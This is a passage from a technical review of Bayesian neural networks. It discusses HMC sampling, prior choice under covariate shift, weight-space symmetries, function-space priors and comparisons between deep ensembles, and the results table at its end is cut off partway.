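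Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this robustness arises because a wide prior favours confident classifiers, and beyond some point more variance cannot make the probabilities more extreme. The individual samples are then overconfident, but their average need not be. If seven of ten samples give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other three give it 0.01, the average is 0.70. Within a single chain, the probability of the correct label for some test images swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Good averaged predictions are therefore compatible with the extreme confidence of single draws that worried Wenzel and colleagues in their prior predictive check.

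### Do the chains cover the posterior?

These results depend on the chains having explored the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues computed R̂ for every predicted probability and found it was below 1.1, a looser threshold than the usual 1.01, for 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For some individual weights R̂ was very large, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. That is a problem if the regions contain different functions, but not if they are permuted copies of one another.

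Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that the chains behind the same published samples did not cover the posterior. All three chains predicted the same label on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on under 60% of the images for some types of corruption. To find out how much of this disagreement came from the limited number of samples, they built artificial chains by resampling the first chain. These agreed on more than 94% of the images for every type of corruption tested. The real chains thus differ by much more than the limited number of samples would explain, and a fourth chain would probably add predictions that the first three lack.

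On ordinary test images, the HMC chains agree fairly well, and a more complete posterior average would probably be at least as accurate. On corrupted images, incomplete sampling could explain some of HMC's poor performance. In a small network trained on MNIST, however, drawing more samples from the same chain only raised accuracy on brightened digits from 22% with 100 samples to 23% with 1,200.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether sampling more weights improves predictions. On small regression tasks, they trained a network, fixed most of its weights and sampled the largest ones with eight HMC chains. On randomly chosen test data, sampling more weights improved predictions at first and then made no further difference. They then sorted the examples by one input feature and tested on the middle 10%, which they had held out of training. On these examples, sampling more weights improved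 predictions at first and then made them worse, although the inference was accurate.

### Why accurate inference fails on corrupted images

HMC did better than a single trained network on clean images, but on the most strongly pixelated images it was 44% accurate and the single network 69%. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means the inputs change between training and use, while the right answer for a given input stays the same.

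In MNIST, many pixels near the border are zero in every training image. In a fully connected network, the weights attached to such a pixel always multiply zero, so they have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the exact posterior for these weights is the prior. The MAP estimate sets them to zero, where the prior density is highest.

Suppose there are 100 such pixels, the prior variance of each weight is 1/100, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 corrupts a test image. The squares of the 100 pixel values then add up to about 900, so in each posterior sample the input to a hidden unit gains a random amount with variance 900 × 0.01 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3. These pixels have no effect on the network at the MAP estimate.

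Averaging over samples does not remove this disturbance, because ReLU is nonlinear. A unit with input −1 on the clean image outputs 0, but with the added noise its average output is 0.76. In a model that is linear in its weights, the disturbances would cancel and the mean prediction would equal the MAP prediction.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, since

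w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

and the second term is zero for every training image. The difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution and disturbs the prediction as soon as noise makes the pixels unequal. For a convolutional layer, the relation must hold within every small patch of the image that a filter sees. Shifting an image leaves these patches much as they were, and convolutional BNNs coped well with it. Random noise breaks every such relation and was among the most damaging corruptions.

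Izmailov and colleagues confirmed the mechanism. They projected the sampled first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. In directions with almost no variation, the weights were distributed almost exactly as under the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 most variable directions hurt the BNN and the MAP network about equally, but noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt the BNN and hardly affected the MAP network.

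Small data sets have the same problem, because a few images do not vary along many directions in input space. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they were equally accurate, at about 90%.

Less accurate approximations of the posterior can avoid this problem. The members of a deep ensemble are approximate MAP estimates, so they also have small weights in the unused directions. A mean-field approximation cannot keep w₁ − w₂ at its prior spread while narrowing w₁ + w₂, so it narrows both. It gives no such protection for pixels that are always black, because each of their weights can return to the prior separately. The table gives accuracies for the fully connected network on MNIST.

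| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The failure therefore comes from the prior, and more accurate inference reveals it. Posterior samples disagree about inputs unlike the training data, which is the uncertainty a BNN is supposed to express. But the isotropic Gaussian prior gives border pixels the same importance as central ones, which is implausible for these images.

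### A prior matched to the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that narrows the weights in the directions where the inputs do not vary:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The prior is called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. Along a principal component with variance σ², the prior variance is ασ² + ε, which equals ε for a pixel that is always black. With ε = 0.0001, the random disturbance in the example above would have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. The other layers keep the isotropic Gaussian.

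The EmpCov prior improved on the Gaussian prior for nearly all corruptions, for the fully connected network on MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest under noise and when the test images came from a different but related data set, and the BNN was competitive with a deep ensemble of ten. With Laplace and Student-t priors, which change the shape of the distribution but still treat the inputs alike, the BNN still did worse than the MAP network. Cooling the posterior also left it worse than the MAP network, helping against noise but little otherwise.

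The repair is incomplete. Under reduced contrast on CIFAR-10, the BNN still did worse than the MAP network. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the EmpCov prior alone gave no large improvement, and Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that limits the sum of the weights in each filter. Limiting this sum makes sense for corruptions that brighten the whole image, since adding a constant to every pixel changes a filter's output by that constant times the sum of its weights.

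The EmpCov prior can also do harm if the training inputs vary most in a misleading direction. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the class of every training image but not of the test images. The fully connected BNN was less accurate with the EmpCov prior (87.0%) than with the Gaussian (90.8%), because the EmpCov prior allowed larger weights on those pixels.

### What a Gaussian prior does to redundant weights

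HMC also showed that most weights in the image network had about the same standard deviation under the posterior as under the prior. Kobialka and colleagues study how this happens in networks with more units than the problem needs, and derive three properties of the posterior.

The first concerns the sizes of the layers' weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of any one layer by 1.01 multiplies the output by 1.01. The fit to the data therefore changes at the same rate whichever layer is scaled. Averaged over the posterior, with a Gaussian prior of variance τ², this implies that

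E‖Wₗ‖²/τ² − dₗ is the same for every layer l

where ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in layer l and dₗ is their number. Under the prior alone, the expression is zero. Suppose τ = 1 and two layers have 1,000 and 100 weights. If the data raise the expected sum of squares in the first from 1,000 to 1,050, they must also raise it in the second from 100 to 150. For layers of equal size, the expected sums are equal. The isotropic Gaussian thus balances the layers on average, although the likelihood does not care how scale is divided between them. Single samples can still be unbalanced.

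A ReLU unit can be split into scaled copies without changing the likelihood or the Gaussian prior density. For example, a unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 2 contributes 4 ReLU(x). Two units with weights (1, 1) and (√3, √3) contribute ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(x), which is the same function, and the squared weights add up to 8 in both cases. These copies have a quarter and three quarters of the original squared norm, but any other split works too.

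Kobialka and colleagues show that, near the smallest-norm weight settings that fit the data, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over proportions that add up to 1. They give its parameter as (p + 1)/2 for a unit with p inputs. Units drawn at random from the Gaussian prior share their total squared norm according to the same distribution. With 15 inputs and four copies, each copy has 25% of the squared norm on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points.

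The exact value of the parameter is doubtful, because Kobialka and colleagues define "close to" as within a fixed distance. For a shrinking neighbourhood of that kind, the parameter would be 1/2, the value they derive for the minimum-norm settings themselves. The standard deviation would then be 25 points, making the split much less even. With either value, the average weight in a copy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies.

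The third property, which they call prior conformity, is that the posterior keeps the prior's variance in redundant directions. In the Laplace approximation this follows from the formula for the null space. A linear network shows it without that approximation:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M) x

If the data fix the slope at 1 and every weight has an N(0, 1) prior, each weight's marginal posterior stays close to its prior, with mean zero and variance close to 1, and the covariance between uₘ and vₘ is 1/M. With 100 hidden units, the correlation within each pair is only about 0.01, but the 100 covariances add up to the slope. Samples preserve these small correlations, while a mean-field approximation discards them. Kobialka and colleagues sampled networks of two sizes and found an intricate pattern of correlations and no sign that the posterior ignored the data, as wide mean-field networks can.

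### Ten million samples

To check these predictions, Kobialka and colleagues ran 10,000 chains of 1,000 samples each for a network with four hidden layers of 16 units and a data set of 1,503 examples. In the middle layers, the posterior distribution of a single weight looked much like its Gaussian prior. In the first and last layers, it had several peaks or was sharply concentrated. They attribute this partly to the biases, which break the scaling argument in those layers. For a much smaller network on the same data, the posterior had clearly separated peaks in the patterns expected from the symmetries.

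Extra units may make sampling easier by connecting these peaks. They also make it less likely that a chain gets stuck where every hidden unit is off and the gradient vanishes. If the incoming weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all M units are off for a positive input is 2⁻ᴹ, which is 1 in 2 for one unit and 1 in 65,536 for 16.

The log predictive density rose quickly as Kobialka and colleagues averaged over more chains, and largely levelled off after 10 to 20 chains for both a fully connected network and a convolutional one. It continued to rise slowly up to 10,000 chains. They conclude that approximating the posterior by sampling is practically feasible. But they scored the chains on test data similar to the training data, and the chains of Izmailov and colleagues also agreed fairly well on such data. These scores therefore don't establish whether 20 chains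 are enough for corrupted inputs, or whether all the chains miss some regions because each starts from a trained network.

### The case for the isotropic Gaussian, and its limits

Kobialka and colleagues defend the isotropic Gaussian prior, arguing that it respects the network's symmetries as far as a proper prior can. It does not respect rescaling, but it selects balanced weights from the infinitely many that rescaling makes equivalent. It also makes the posterior easy to predict, because weights that the data do not determine look like draws from the prior. On this view, a prior on weights is meaningful even though nobody has beliefs about individual weights.

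This is a good argument that the Gaussian handles equivalent weights sensibly, but it does not establish that the Gaussian gives sensible probabilities to different functions. Conformity to the prior is harmless in directions that never change the function, such as moving norm between copies of a unit. In directions that are flat only on the training inputs, it causes BNNs to fail on noisy images.

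The theory mainly concerns fully connected ReLU networks, though the experiments include convolutional and residual ones. The balance between layers holds for the whole posterior under mild conditions, but the Dirichlet result holds only near the minimum-norm settings and for one fixed assignment of copies to original units. Kobialka and colleagues consider it plausible that the posterior has substantial mass near those settings, but this is hard to reconcile with prior conformity. If 600 of a network's weight directions are redundant and keep a variance of 1, typical samples have a squared norm of at least 600, which is usually far more than the minimum needed to fit the data.

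### Removing symmetric copies and scaling up

Wiese and colleagues recommend running many short chains from different starting points instead of a single long one, because the symmetries of tanh networks give each function many equivalent copies in weight space. Prediction needs only one copy, so a long chain wastes computation if it moves between copies, and it does not matter if separate chains end up in different ones. Wiese and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the number of chains needed to find all the functionally different modes. Finally, they map finished samples back to a single copy, which makes the posterior easier to interpret and perhaps to approximate by a formula.

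Other work removes the redundancy before or during sampling, as Laurent and others (2024) did for rescaling. Kobialka and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less in large networks with a Gaussian prior, where the separate posterior peaks merge, but they did not compare samplers with and without this step.

Recent samplers reduce the computation by starting from trained networks. In the Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles of Sommer and others (2025), each chain starts from one member of a deep ensemble, then moves with constant total energy while its direction changes at random. Kobialka and colleagues ran the method with 50,000 tuning steps per chain, followed by 10,000 steps from which they kept 1,000 samples. On two small data sets, each member took 8 to 12 times as long as an ordinary ensemble member.

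With equal running time on the airfoil data, ten such chains had a log predictive density of 0.77, against 0.03 for a deep ensemble of 125 networks. On a small classification task with 351 examples, one chain scored −0.154 and a deep ensemble of 8,000 networks scored −0.292. This is strong evidence that local sampling can improve predictions in ways that adding networks to an ensemble does not, at least for networks with several hundred weights and little data.

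The gains were smaller on images. Kobialka and colleagues used a stochastic-gradient sampler for a residual network with 76,000 weights on CIFAR-10, which took about 25% longer than training the deep ensemble.

| Method | Accuracy | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 78.5% | −1.673 |
| Mean-field inference | 71.3% | −0.841 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 82.2% | −0.534 |
| Ten sampled chains | 82.7% | −0.515 |

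The Laplace baseline was probably badly tuned, since Immer and colleagues reached −0.601 with linearised Laplace at a similar accuracy on the same images. The comparison with the deep ensemble is more informative. The chains beat it by half a point of accuracy and kept a small lead in much larger ensembles. With 1,000 members on FashionMNIST, the sampled ensemble was 87.15% accurate and the deep ensemble 87.06%. Jordahn and colleagues found that large ensembles built from local approximations fell behind plain ones.

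## Placing the prior on functions instead of weights

The isotropic Gaussian prior treats equivalent weights sensibly, but it may favour functions that don't suit the problem. A modeller can instead put a prior directly on functions, usually a Gaussian process, whose kernel is easier to interpret than a weight variance. Under the radial basis function (RBF) kernel α² exp(−(x − x′)²/l²), α is the typical size of the function and the lengthscale l sets how quickly it varies. With l = 1, function values have a correlation of 0.37 at inputs one unit apart and 0.02 at inputs two units apart. Other kernels give periodic or rougher functions.

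Inference over functions should in principle remove both suspected causes of poor BNN predictions. The prior would express the modeller's beliefs about functions, and weight settings that compute the same function would count as one hypothesis.

### A divergence that ignores equivalent weights

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, show that if an approximate posterior q and a prior p are both distributions over the weights of the same network, then

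KL(functions under q ‖ functions under p) ≤ KL(q ‖ p)

The KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior is the same over functions as over weights if every weight setting computes a different function. The function-space divergence does not depend on how the weights are labelled, and using it gives an ELBO at least as close to the log evidence as the weight-space divergence does.

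For the sum of 100 weights, the mean-field Gaussian with the correct predictive variance has a penalty of 181 over the weights. The penalty on the sum alone would be only 1.8, which is too small to push the approximation back towards the prior.

This holds only if the sum is the only output that matters. If inputs can give the weights different signs, different weights compute different functions, and the divergence over whole functions is 181 again. Inference over functions therefore merges weight settings that agree on every input, but not those that agree only on the training inputs. How much of the mean-field problem remains depends on which inputs are used to compare functions.

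### Tuning a weight prior to match a Gaussian process

The least disruptive approach keeps a prior on weights but adjusts it until random networks resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, measure the resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. An equivalent definition is

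W = max over φ of { E_GP[φ(f)] − E_network[φ(f)] }

where φ is any function whose slope never exceeds 1. Suppose that at one input the network's output has a standard deviation of 3 under its prior and the target has 1. The best φ is −|f|, which averages −0.80 under the target and −2.39 under the network prior, so the distance is 1.60. Reducing the network's standard deviation to 1 brings it to zero.

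For many inputs at once, φ is itself a small neural network. For their regression tasks, Tran and colleagues repeat these steps:

- Choose 100 inputs, 70 from the training data and 30 at random from the input range.
- Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 from the network prior at those inputs, and train φ to separate them, redrawing the functions at each of 200 steps.
- Change the settings of the weight prior by one step to reduce the distance.

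The method needs only samples, which is useful because the density of the network's function prior has no convenient formula. Minimising an estimated KL divergence instead improved the match for a few iterations, then made it worse.

The simplest version tunes one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. A hierarchical version draws each layer's variance from an inverse-gamma distribution and tunes that distribution. The table gives the NLL on CIFAR-10 of networks sampled by a stochastic-gradient method without data augmentation. The fixed Gaussian has a weight variance of one over the number of inputs to a unit and a bias variance of 1.

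| Prior or method | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian | 0.748 | 0.498 | 0.581 |
| Fixed Gaussian, cooled | 0.756 | 0.396 | 0.540 |
| Gaussian matched to a Gaussian process | 0.736 | 0.429 | 0.518 |
| Fixed hierarchical | 0.721 | 0.409 | 0.435 |
| Hierarchical matched to a Gaussian process | 0.695 | 0.381 | 0.413 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.855 | 0.393 | 0.776 |

Matching improved both kinds of prior in all three networks. But between half and seven eighths of the total improvement over the fixed Gaussian came from making the variances random, without any Gaussian process. In PreResNet-20, cooling the fixed Gaussian's posterior helped more than matching the Gaussian did.

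These gains probably come more from scale than from knowledge about images. The RBF kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so it contains no information about what a cat looks like. When each layer of a ReLU network has only two variances, matching can correct overconfidence and the balance between weights and biases, but little else.

A comparison with ordinary tuning supports this reading. For a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues tried nine values for each of the four variances and cross-validated all 6,561 combinations. The search took just over a day on 512 processor cores, whereas matching could run on a laptop, but it found slightly better settings. Matching therefore saved computation but did not find a prior that weight-space tuning could not. Matching did perform better than choosing the variances by maximising a Laplace estimate of p(D).

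The user must still choose a kernel, the priors on its hyperparameters and the inputs at which to match the network's prior to the target. The computation grows with the cube of the number of those inputs, but not with the size of the data set. A more flexible version transforms the Gaussian weights through a sequence of learned functions and matches the target more closely. Its number of parameters grows with the number of weights, so it was used only for fully connected networks.

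A wide network's kernel depends on its activation function as well as its variances, so learning the activation function gives more freedom in matching the target prior. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, tune the activation and the variances in a network with one wide hidden layer. They replace the trained φ with the closed formula for the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians, which is (3 − 1)² = 4 in the example above. Learning the activation alone usually gave a poor match, but learning it together with the variances gave a much better one. Their shallow network matched or beat the deeper networks of Tran and colleagues on a small problem, but they did not show that the method works for image classifiers.

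### Variational inference over functions

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, drop the weight prior and maximise

E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(functions under q ‖ Gaussian process)

The KL divergence between two distributions over functions has no simple density formula. "Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks" proves that it equals the largest KL divergence between the function values at any finite set of inputs. This suggests adversarial training, which alternates between improving the network and searching for the inputs where it differs most from the prior. That approach generalised poorly because the worst inputs tend to lie close to the training data, so training did not push the network towards the prior elsewhere. The paper therefore samples the inputs, some from the training data and some from the region where predictions are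 needed, and estimates the gradient of the divergence from function samples.

On small regression tasks, the method often beat mean-field inference over weights. Its log predictive density was −2.30 against −2.60 on Boston Housing and −1.03 against −2.41 on a yacht data set, but slightly worse on a wine data set. Of five larger data sets, the method did better on two, equally well on one and worse on two.

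The method also performs better with wide networks. In a set of decision tasks where a learner incurs a loss for poor choices, widening a mean-field network from 50 to 500 units raised its average loss from 53% to 66% of the loss from random choice. The function-space network's loss stayed at about 42%, which was no better than the 42% of the Gaussian process that supplied its prior.

The comparison with mean-field inference does not isolate the effect of weight priors. For the regression tasks, Sun and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process prior to the training data first, while the mean-field baseline used a standard Gaussian prior on weights. They also weighted the KL term by the batch size instead of the size of the data set to control overfitting, because the divergence computed on a finite set of inputs underestimates the full divergence. With 455 training examples and batches of 20,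 the prior counts about 23 times as heavily as Bayes' rule prescribes, which is the opposite of a cold posterior.

### Why the divergence can be infinite

The full KL divergence between a neural network's distribution over functions and a Gaussian process prior is usually infinite. For example, the one-weight network f(x) = wx always outputs twice as much at x = 2 as at x = 1, so its pairs of outputs lie on a line in the plane. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite because the network puts all its probability on the line.

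Burt and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from a Bayesian neural network's distribution over functions to a Gaussian process prior is infinite. Their proof covers any model with finitely many weights whose outputs change smoothly enough with those weights, including deep networks with ReLU or tanh units, and any non-degenerate Gaussian process. With k weights and k + 1 inputs, the model's possible outputs fill a region of zero volume, to which the Gaussian process assigns zero probability.

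Even when the prior and the approximate posterior are both neural networks, the prior can give probability zero to the functions that the approximate posterior produces. This happens, for example, with ReLU networks that have one input and one hidden layer, if the two networks differ in width. With probability one, such a network with k hidden units computes a function with k + 1 straight pieces. The prior's support also matters for sampling. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) points out that samplers designed for finitely many dimensions often degrade as the grid of inputs becomes finer.

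The divergence cannot rank networks' approximations to Gaussian processes, because it is infinite for all of them. Burt and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the approximations are bad. Comparing functions at finitely many inputs avoids the infinity but introduces another error. In Bayesian linear regression, where the exact answer is known, they found that using finite sets of inputs led to some overfitting. If the set stays fixed, the prior constrains the weights only in directions that change the function at those inputs.

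### Keeping the prior within the network's reach

In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) keep the divergence finite by deriving the function prior from a Gaussian on the weights of the same network. They compute the divergence using a first-order approximation of the network, so that the outputs at any finite set of inputs are Gaussian. To save computation, they treat only the last layer exactly and draw a single sample for the earlier layers. They use the original network for predictions.

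At each training step they compute the divergence at sampled context inputs, with a prior that is highly uncertain there. The choice of these inputs strongly affects the results. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with a ResNet-18, and FashionMNIST images from handwritten digits with a smaller network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 87.0% |
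| Mean-field inference over weights | 92.1% | 93.1% |
| Function space, single-colour context images | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Function space, related context images | 98.1% | 99.8% |

The related images were CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, and handwritten Japanese characters for FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the method with single-colour context images was no better than ordinary training, so the gain came from training the network to be uncertain about other photographs. Those photographs provide useful extra information, but a user could also exploit it without Bayesian inference.

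The accuracy results are more informative about inference. On CIFAR-10, function-space inference reached 93.6% accuracy and mean-field inference reached 90.0%, although both used Gaussian priors on weights. A deep ensemble reached 95.1% with an ECE of 0.019, and an ensemble of function-space networks reached 95.2% with an ECE of 0.013. The function-space networks in that ensemble used single-colour context images, so its small advantage did not depend on related photographs.

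### Regularising the divergence

Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, allow a genuine Gaussian process prior by adding a small variance γ to both distributions before comparing them. In the example of f(x) = wx, suppose the prior has variance 1 at right angles to the line, where the network has none. That direction then contributes

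½ [γ/(1 + γ) − 1 − log(γ/(1 + γ))]

which is 11.0 for γ = 10⁻¹⁰, 1.8 for γ = 0.01 and 0.1 for γ = 1. It grows without limit as γ shrinks, but for any fixed γ it is the same whatever the variance of w, so it does not distort the choice of w. A larger γ weakens the prior. They set γ to 10⁻¹⁰ and use the linearised network throughout training. The result is a generalised form of variational inference, because the objective is no longer a bound on log p(D).

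They compared the method with linearised Laplace, the exact Gaussian process and variational implicit processes. Variational implicit processes keep a network's weight-induced prior but use a Gaussian process for the posterior. The table gives the log predictive densities for the regression tasks small enough for the exact Gaussian process. In the last row, the task is to reconstruct ocean currents from 20 buoy measurements, with a kernel based on fluid physics.

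| Data set | Regularised function-space | Weight-induced prior, Gaussian process inference | Linearised Laplace | Exact Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.73 | −0.72 | −0.81 | −1.59 |
| Concrete | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.72 | −2.10 |
| Energy | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.30 | −0.21 |
| Wine | −1.29 | −1.26 | −1.25 | −1.22 |
| Yacht | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.68 | −0.91 |
| Ocean currents | −6.63 | −11.63 | Not tried | −0.51 |

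On the ocean current data, the Gaussian process prior improved the network, but the exact Gaussian process did much better. When a kernel describes the problem this well and there is little data, using a neural network only adds error.

On Boston, Concrete, Energy and Yacht, the network predicted far better than the exact Gaussian process posterior it was supposed to approximate, so its success there cannot come from faithful inference under the Gaussian process prior. Either the network's architecture must supply something the kernel lacks, or the approximation must correct for a poor kernel.

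The method requires choosing a kernel and a set of comparison inputs. Rough kernels need more comparison inputs, and small ReLU networks underfitted with smooth kernels. For a network trained on FashionMNIST, using Japanese characters instead of random comparison inputs raised the accuracy of detecting unfamiliar images from 85.3% to 99.7%, but lowered the log predictive density on ordinary test images from −0.260 to −0.294.

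### A Laplace approximation with a Gaussian process prior

Cinquin and Pförtner (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, combine a Gaussian process prior with the Laplace approximation. They linearise the network, so that the training objective becomes a negative log posterior over the weights, and apply the approximation to that. If C is a finite set of inputs, K the kernel matrix at C and f_C the network's outputs there, a Gaussian process with mean zero penalises the outputs by

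½ f_Cᵀ K⁻¹ f_C

in place of weight decay. With the Jacobian J_C at the same inputs, the linearised network has the covariance

(GGN + J_Cᵀ K⁻¹ J_C)⁻¹

The new term replaces αI, the contribution of the isotropic Gaussian. For the network w₁ ReLU(w₂x) + w₃ at the weights (1, 1, 0), the isotropic prior with variance 1 gives the linearised output a variance of 1 at x = −1 and 3 at x = 1. If C contains these two inputs, the new term instead gives the output the variances specified by the kernel, which could be 1 at both inputs.

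The new term also treats equivalent weights correctly. Increasing w₁ and decreasing w₂ by the same small amount leaves the linearised function unchanged, so both the GGN and the new term are zero in that direction. The matrix therefore has no ordinary inverse, so the user must leave such directions out, which does not affect linearised predictions.

Cinquin and Pförtner report that the method stays competitive on standard supervised problems, a weaker result than improving on a tuned weight prior. To avoid storing the large matrices, they compute only the products of these matrices with vectors. The method requires training with the new penalty, whereas the ordinary Laplace approximation leaves a trained network's predictions unchanged. *laplax: Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) includes the method in a software library and illustrates it on a noisy sine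 curve with a periodic kernel.

The two kinds of prior can be combined. In *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, Lee, Koo and Kim (2026) train a network to output the rate of change of a ship's position and speed. They keep the Gaussian prior on the weights and add a kernel penalty of this form at a fixed set of typical ship states. The penalty is always finite and takes little extra computation with 20 to 50 states. Adding it improved accuracy and calibration over the weight prior alone. But the weight prior's KL term remains, so weights that give the same function can still receive different penalties.

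### Priors learned from other data

If nobody can write down a suitable kernel, a prior can come from examples of similar functions. Rudner and colleagues suggest using a network trained on an earlier task to set the prior for a new one. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, learn the prior from synthetic functions. Their network takes a random index z as an extra input, and each value of z gives one function. Before using any measurements, they train part of the network to reproduce a different draw from a Gaussian process for each z. They then freeze that part and train the rest on the real data, so that the functions agree near the data and keep their learned variety elsewhere.

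On synthetic functions, this prior gave about the same log loss as simpler ones when predicting single inputs. It was better at predicting several outputs together, which matters when a laboratory chooses a batch of compounds to test. In a search for compounds that block the protein EGFR, the method found equally potent ones in up to five times fewer rounds than a greedy search. About 33,000 of the 46,000 compounds were synthetic decoys with labels drawn from a Gaussian process, so the test favoured a prior learned from such draws. The gain of up to tenfold on a company's own library of real compounds is better evidence.

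With a learned prior, the difficulty is finding a relevant source of functions rather than choosing a kernel. A learned prior can be as misleading as a hand-written one if the new problem differs from those it was learned from.

### Seeking the most likely function

A user who wants a single network could look for the most likely function instead of the most likely weights. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* shows that this criterion does not depend on the parameterisation, and that optimising it gives more probable functions than the usual MAP estimate does. The solutions often lie at flat minima and are more robust to overfitting.

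The criterion can fail completely in the two-weight network w₁ ReLU(w₂x). Under an N(0, I) prior, the density of the slope a = w₁w₂ grows without limit as a approaches zero. With Gaussian noise, the zero function has positive likelihood for any data, so its posterior density is also infinite. Suppose the only observation is an output of 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01. The criterion then selects the zero function, although slopes between −0.01 and 0.01 from weights with w₂ > 0 have a posterior probability of about 10⁻²². Averaging over the posterior avoids this problem because it weights functions by probability rather than density.

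The most likely function also depends on how we measure functions. Describing the line by the cube of its slope changes the density and can move its peak, just as replacing a weight with its logarithm does. A user must therefore choose how to measure functions, for instance by their values at a set of inputs.

### Whether the gains show that weight priors were at fault

A function-space method that beats a BNN with a weight prior usually changes the inference and the available information as well as the prior. In the experiments of Cinquin and Bamler, the regularised method with a Gaussian process prior beat variational implicit processes, which use a weight-induced prior, on six of eleven regression tasks and lost on five. Changing the inference therefore appears to matter at least as much as replacing the prior. The cross-validation experiment of Tran and colleagues also supports this,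 since ordinary tuning of weight variances slightly outperformed matching to a Gaussian process.

Weight priors fall short when the modeller knows something that their variances cannot express. Sun and colleagues trained networks on 20 noisy points from 2 sin(4x). Mean-field inference could not fit the points. It fitted them when the KL term was reduced a thousandfold, but it did not continue the wave beyond them. With a periodic kernel, the function-space network continued the wave much as the exact Gaussian process did. With an RBF kernel it did not, so the gain came from knowing that the function was periodic.

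In image classification, no one has a kernel that describes, for example, which photographs show cats. The gains came mainly from a better output scale, inference that underfits less, and context images that teach the network when to be uncertain. The N(0, 1) prior with poorly chosen scaling was a fault in some baselines, but these experiments do not show that a well-scaled Gaussian prior on weights is the main reason Bayesian image classifiers predict poorly.

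## Why large ensembles of Bayesian networks lose to plain ensembles

Ensembles of long sampling chains and of function-space networks slightly outperformed plain deep ensembles. Ensembles of local posteriors that need less computation lose their advantage over plain ensembles as they grow. Jordahn and colleagues showed this by adding local posteriors to already trained networks, so each Bayesian ensemble and its plain counterpart contained the same networks.

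### The comparison

Jordahn and colleagues used four data sets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for images, SST-2 for the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and QM9 for predicting an energy of small molecules. They tried two sizes of network on CIFAR-10, which makes five settings in all. In each setting they trained 30 networks from different random starts, with weight decay, and fitted three local posteriors around each trained network:

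- SWAG
- a Laplace approximation of the last layer only, with all earlier weights fixed
- the same Laplace approximation refined by a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations trained to bring the Gaussian closer to the true posterior of the last layer

They also scored SWA, a single network at the mean of the SWAG snapshots. SWAG mainly adds the spread around that mean. From each pool of 30 they formed 30 random ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. In each Bayesian ensemble, they counted the members equally and divided 200 samples of the network weights among them.

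They tuned each member separately for log predictive density on validation data. For the Laplace approximation they chose the prior variance from 21 values, and for SWAG they usually chose the step size from 21 values. The table gives each method's average rank on log predictive density, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Members | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
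| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
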